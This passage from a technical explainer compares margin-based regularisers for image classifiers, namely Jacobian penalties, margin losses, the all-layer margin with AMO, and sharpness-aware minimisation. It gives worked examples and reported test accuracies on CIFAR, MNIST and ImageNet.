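Suppose there are two classes, and the two rows of J are perpendicular with squared lengths 9 and 1. For a unit vector v at angle θ, ‖vJ‖² is 9cos²θ + sin²θ, which averages 5 over all angles. Multiplying by the number of classes gives 10, the sum of the squared lengths. One random vector per image was enough, because the errors largely cancel over a batch. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and at most about twice as long in the other measurements.

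Sokolić and colleagues reported the following test accuracies, in per cent. The first network used the full Jacobian, and the other two used the version that takes less compute.

| Network and dataset | Training images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.86 | 66.15 |
| All-CNN, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 76.35 | 80.57 |
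| All-CNN, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 87.44 | 88.95 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 55.69 | 62.79 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 71.79 | 78.70 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 50,000, augmented | 93.34 | 94.32 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | all | 28.29 | 35.69 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | all, augmented | 46.75 | 47.51 |

The gains are largest, at 4 to 7 points, with 10,000 images or fewer. On the full CIFAR-10 set they are 1.0 to 1.5 points, which still removes 12% to 15% of the errors. On ImageNet the penalty added 7.4 points without augmentation but only 0.8 points with it. The larger gain is almost exactly what weight decay alone added to Inception V3 in the 2016 experiments. Both ImageNet baselines are weak, partly because Sokolić and colleagues shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels.

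The ImageNet run without augmentation also shows that the generalisation gap can shrink much more than test error does. The penalty cut the gap from 61.5 to 23.8 points, mostly by lowering training accuracy from 89.8% to 59.5%.

Sokolić and colleagues derived the penalty from a bound on the generalisation gap that depends on the input margin γ and on the number k of directions in which real images vary. The bound does not grow with the network's depth or width, but it grows exponentially with k. With ten classes, k = 10, 50,000 images and data spread over only twice the margin in each direction, the bound is about 1,700%, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 100%. Like the 2017 theorem, it can be used to design a penalty but not to predict how much the penalty will help.

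Hoffman and colleagues found less benefit on CIFAR-10. They trained a network with four convolutional layers, repeating the full-data runs five times and the other runs fifteen times. The table lists test accuracy in per cent and the size of J on test images.

| Regulariser | 1 image per class | 30 images per class | All images | Size of J, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 26.6 | 76.8 | 115.1 |
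| L2 penalty | 13.9 | 26.6 | 77.8 | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 12.9 | 31.4 | 80.7 | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 14.9 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| All three | 15.0 | 33.4 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

The penalty reduced sensitivity on unseen images by a factor of almost 30, so its effect here seems to extend beyond the training images. But test error rose by 1.4 points on the full dataset. Dropout made the network more sensitive than it was with no regulariser, yet gave the lowest test error. A small Jacobian was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good accuracy in this network.

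The strength of the penalty may explain why the two groups disagree. Hoffman and colleagues chose it on MNIST and used it on CIFAR-10 without further tuning, because they wanted robustness to altered images. Sokolić and colleagues used a weaker penalty on the full CIFAR-10 set than on small samples. A weaker penalty might have helped Hoffman's network, though probably not as much as dropout did.

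### Estimating the distance to the boundary

A small Jacobian enlarges the input margin only if the logit margin does not shrink with it. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by including the ratio of the logit margin to the Jacobian's size in the loss.

Let g(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of another class, and let ∇g be its gradient with respect to the pixels. A small change δ to the image changes g to approximately g(x) + δ·∇g. The image reaches the boundary when this is zero, so δ·∇g must equal −g(x). For a given length of δ, the product is most negative when δ points directly against the gradient, where it equals −‖δ‖ × ‖∇g‖. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

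‖δ‖ = g(x) / ‖∇g‖

If an image has two pixels, with g = 2 and ∇g = (3, 4), the gradient has length 5 and the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The corresponding change to the image is (−0.24, −0.32), which lowers g by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. If we instead measure a change by the largest change to any pixel, the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 2/7 ≈ 0.29. The formula is exact for a linear classifier but approximate for a network, because a network's gradient varies with the image.

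The loss penalises each image by the amount its estimated distance from the boundary falls short of a target γ. With a target of 1, the penalty is 0.6 for an image at distance 0.4 on the correct side of the boundary and 1.4 for an image at the same distance on the wrong side. Elsayed and colleagues apply the same formula at hidden layers, replacing the pixels with the layer's activations. For CIFAR-10 they chose five evenly spaced layers, including the input and the output. Their targets for these layers were between 5,000 and 20,000, probably so far above any distance the network could reach that the penalty was never zero. If so, minimising the loss amounts to raising the average distance.

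Differentiating the formula exactly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues instead treat the divisor as a constant in each update and recompute it at the next step, so each update raises the logit gap but does not directly lower the sensitivity. The exact and approximate versions gave nearly the same accuracy on MNIST. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

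The margin loss did not lower test error on full datasets. On MNIST, the margin and cross-entropy networks both reached 99.4% accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 all the networks reached about 90%. Yet plots from the full-data CIFAR-10 runs show that the margin loss enlarged margins, measured by estimated distance, at the input, a hidden layer and the output.

The loss did help with scarce or mislabelled data. Its best version gained about 3.7 points over cross-entropy with 68 MNIST images, and 2.5 points with 5% or 1% of the CIFAR-10 images. With wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 training set, two of the three versions gained 4 to 10 points. These results run counter to Breiman's dilemma, in which larger margins on noisy data accompany more test errors. The loss suits noisy labels in that it limits the influence of a single mislabelled image. Its penalty rises only in proportion to how far the image is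 on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and Elsayed and colleagues also cap it.

Margins at hidden layers mattered more than the input margin. On MNIST, networks trained to enlarge the margin at every layer did better than networks trained to enlarge only the input margin, both with noisy labels and with few training images.

### The all-layer margin

Elsayed and colleagues measure the distance at each layer separately. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, perturb all the layers at once. Write f₁, f₂, … for the network's layers and δ₁, δ₂, … for the perturbations. The perturbed network computes

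h₁ = f₁(x) + δ₁‖x‖

h₂ = f₂(h₁) + δ₂‖h₁‖

and so on up to the output. The all-layer margin m of an image is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) that makes the network misclassify it. Multiplying each perturbation by the size of the layer's input puts all the layers on the same scale.

Suppose each layer has one unit and multiplies its input by 2, the input is 1, and a positive output means a correct answer. With three layers, the perturbed output is (2 + δ₁)(2 + δ₂)(2 + δ₃), where δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the perturbations at each layer. The smallest perturbation that brings the output to zero sets one δ to −2 and leaves the others at 0, so the all-layer margin is 2. The output margin is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Doubling all the weights multiplies the output margin by 8 but the all-layer margin only by 2.

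Wei and Ma proved that a network with no training errors has a test error of at most, apart from constants and logarithms,

(C₁ + C₂ + …)/√n × √(average of 1/m² over the training images)

where C₁, C₂ and so on measure the complexity of the layers and grow in proportion to their weights. The complexities add up instead of multiplying. The average of 1/m² depends on all the margins but gives most weight to the small ones. If 99% of the images have a margin of 1 and the rest have 0.1, the few small margins double it.

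The product of spectral norms disappears because replacing a layer with a similar one changes the all-layer margin by an amount that does not grow with the spectral norms. In the proof by Bartlett and colleagues, later layers magnify the error of each replacement. With three layers of spectral norm 2, replacement errors of ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ add up to 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃. Wei and Ma observe that perturbing a layer's output can have exactly the same effect as replacing the layer, so the same errors change the all-layer margin by at most √(ε₁² + ε₂² + ε₃²). If all three errors equal ε, this is about 1.7ε instead of 7ε.

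The network still magnifies disturbances, however, and this now affects the value of m. To a first approximation, the all-layer margin m is the logit margin divided by a combined sensitivity. Each layer contributes one term to this sensitivity, the size of the layer's input times the slope of the output with respect to that layer, and the terms are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With a logit margin of 2 and terms of 3 and 4, m is about 2/√(3² + 4²) = 0.4. If a network doubles every disturbance at each layer around its training images, m shrinks exponentially with depth. The bound improves on the 2017 theorem because it uses the sensitivity at each training image instead of the worst case over all inputs.

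The bound is still uninformative for ordinary networks. A fully connected layer with 1,000 units and a typical length-preserving matrix has a complexity of about 2,600, and dividing by √50,000 gives 12. The all-layer margin of such a network is at most 1, because a perturbation of size 1 can cancel the layer's whole output. The bound on test error is therefore at least 1,200%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

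### Training for a larger all-layer margin

Finding the exact all-layer margin of a deep network is probably impractical, so Wei and Ma look for perturbations that raise the loss. Their algorithm, All-layer Margin Optimization (AMO), handles each batch as follows.

1. Set the perturbations of every layer to zero for each image.
2. Run the images through the network, adding to each layer's output its perturbation times the size of that output.
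3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the perturbations, and move them a short way in the direction that raises the loss. A penalty on their size, λ‖δ‖², pulls them back towards zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times.
5. Run the images through the network again with the final perturbations, and update the weights to lower this perturbed loss, with weight decay as usual.

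In the experiments they took only one step, of size 0.01, starting from zero. The penalty on the perturbations then has no effect, because there is nothing to pull back. To first order, the update is the same as adding to the loss

0.005 × (sum over layers of ‖h‖² × ‖∂loss/∂h‖²)

where h is a layer's output. AMO therefore works much like a Jacobian penalty at every layer, except that it penalises the sensitivity of the loss and so has little effect on images that the network already classifies confidently. The extra forward and backward pass roughly doubles the cost of a training step.

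Wei and Ma trained two wide residual networks, with 16 and 28 layers. The table lists their test error in per cent.

| Dataset | Setting | 16 layers, standard | 16 layers, AMO | 28 layers, standard | 28 layers, AMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | usual augmentation | 4.15 | 3.42 | 3.82 | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | no augmentation | 9.59 | 6.74 | 8.28 | 6.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% random labels | 9.43 | 6.72 | 8.17 | 6.01 |
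| CIFAR-100 | usual augmentation | 20.12 | 19.14 | 18.85 | 17.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | no augmentation | 31.94 | 26.09 | 30.04 | 24.67 |

With augmentation, AMO removed about a fifth of the errors on CIFAR-10 and about a twentieth on CIFAR-100. Without augmentation or with random labels, it removed 18% to 30%. These results are more convincing than most of those for logit-gap losses, because the baselines are strong and already include weight decay. However, each figure is the lowest error reached at any point in a single run, which makes both methods look better than they are and leaves the variation between runs unknown. An improvement of 0.82 points is 82 images out of 10,000, and all ten comparisons favour AMO, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Wei and Ma also found that dropout, which perturbs hidden layers at random, did not bring the same improvement.

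### Perturbing the weights instead

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* had found that sharpness, or how easily small changes to the weights spoil the network, predicted the generalisation gap better than raw logit margins did. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) turns sharpness into a training method, known as SAM. At each step, SAM computes the gradient g of the batch's loss, moves the weights w a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss,

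w′ = w + ρg/‖g‖

and computes the gradient again at w′. It then applies that second gradient to the original weights w. The paper reports lower test error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Like AMO with one step, SAM needs about twice the usual computation.

For a single image, perturbing activations is equivalent to perturbing weights. In a fully connected layer with input h, adding δ‖h‖ to the output has the same effect as adding the matrix δhᵀ/‖h‖ to the weights, and this matrix has the same norm as δ. If an image has an all-layer margin of 0.4, no change to the weight matrices with a combined norm below 0.4 can make the network misclassify it. Wei and Ma therefore describe the all-layer margin as a kind of sharpness.

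When there is more than one image, the methods differ because AMO finds a separate perturbation for each image, while SAM searches for one weight change that raises the average loss of the whole batch. A weight change that raises the loss on one image may lower it on another, so SAM protects against fewer perturbations. In a convolutional layer, the same weights also act at every position in the image, which restricts SAM's changes further.

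Yoshida and Miyato found that sharp solutions can still generalise well. They computed the largest curvature of the loss, a common measure of sharpness, for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Networks trained with regularisers tended to have sharper solutions than the unregularised network, and those trained with the spectral penalty generalised well despite having the sharpest. Yoshida and Miyato attribute this sharpness to the small size of regularised weights, since a change of a given size is large relative to them. The all-layer margin also grows with the weights, which is why the bound divides the layers' complexities by it. A regulariser that measured only the absolute distance to a mistake could therefore reach its target by enlarging the weights.

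### Larger input margins and clean images

A noise test by Bartlett and colleagues showed that, within one network, images with larger margins are harder to disturb. They asked whether their bounds might also suggest a defence against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. But the test used noisy copies of training images, not new photographs, and compared images within one network. It therefore does not show whether a network with larger margins overall makes fewer mistakes on clean images.

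Adversarial training deliberately enlarges input margins. For each image, it searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed image with the original label, so the network has to give the same answer in a region around each training image. A Jacobian penalty approximates adversarial training, because the worst change of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the size of the loss gradient at the pixels, which under cross-entropy is at most √2 times the size of J. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) makes this argument precise and reports that smaller Jacobians can improve accuracy on both clean and attacked MNIST images.

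Adversarial training has had mixed effects on clean accuracy. In Yoshida and Miyato's table, it beat no regularisation in four of the eight settings, lost in three and tied in one, with changes between −1.7 and +1.2 points. They used a mild form that put half the weight on clean images. On MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues saw no benefit from adversarial training when images were few or labels were wrong, although their own margin loss helped in both cases. Stronger forms, which search for the worst change in several steps, often raise clean test error. Wei and Ma cite research on this trade-off, and also work in which adding adversarial images to the training data improved clean accuracy.

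One reason for a trade-off is geometric. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their input margins cannot add up to more than D. Requiring large margins everywhere pushes the boundary towards the midpoint between them, even when one class varies much more and needs more room. Much of the required margin also lies in directions in which real images never vary, and Mouton and colleagues found that margins in those directions predict test accuracy poorly.

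*Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021), a survey, concludes that large margins improve both generalisation and robustness, and cites the Jacobian penalty among its evidence. The gains on small training sets support this. On full datasets, however, robustness can improve without a matching gain in clean accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues found that strengthening their penalty could typically double the distance an input must move to fool a network, with little loss of clean accuracy. If a larger input margin were enough to lower test error, doubling it should have lowered the error visibly.

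Elsayed and colleagues also found on ImageNet that a margin loss improved robustness to attack but not test accuracy. Inception V3 reached 78% test accuracy with either cross-entropy or the margin loss. The researchers attacked both networks by shifting every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss. Under one such attack, accuracy was 33% for the network trained with cross-entropy and 44% for the one trained with the margin loss.
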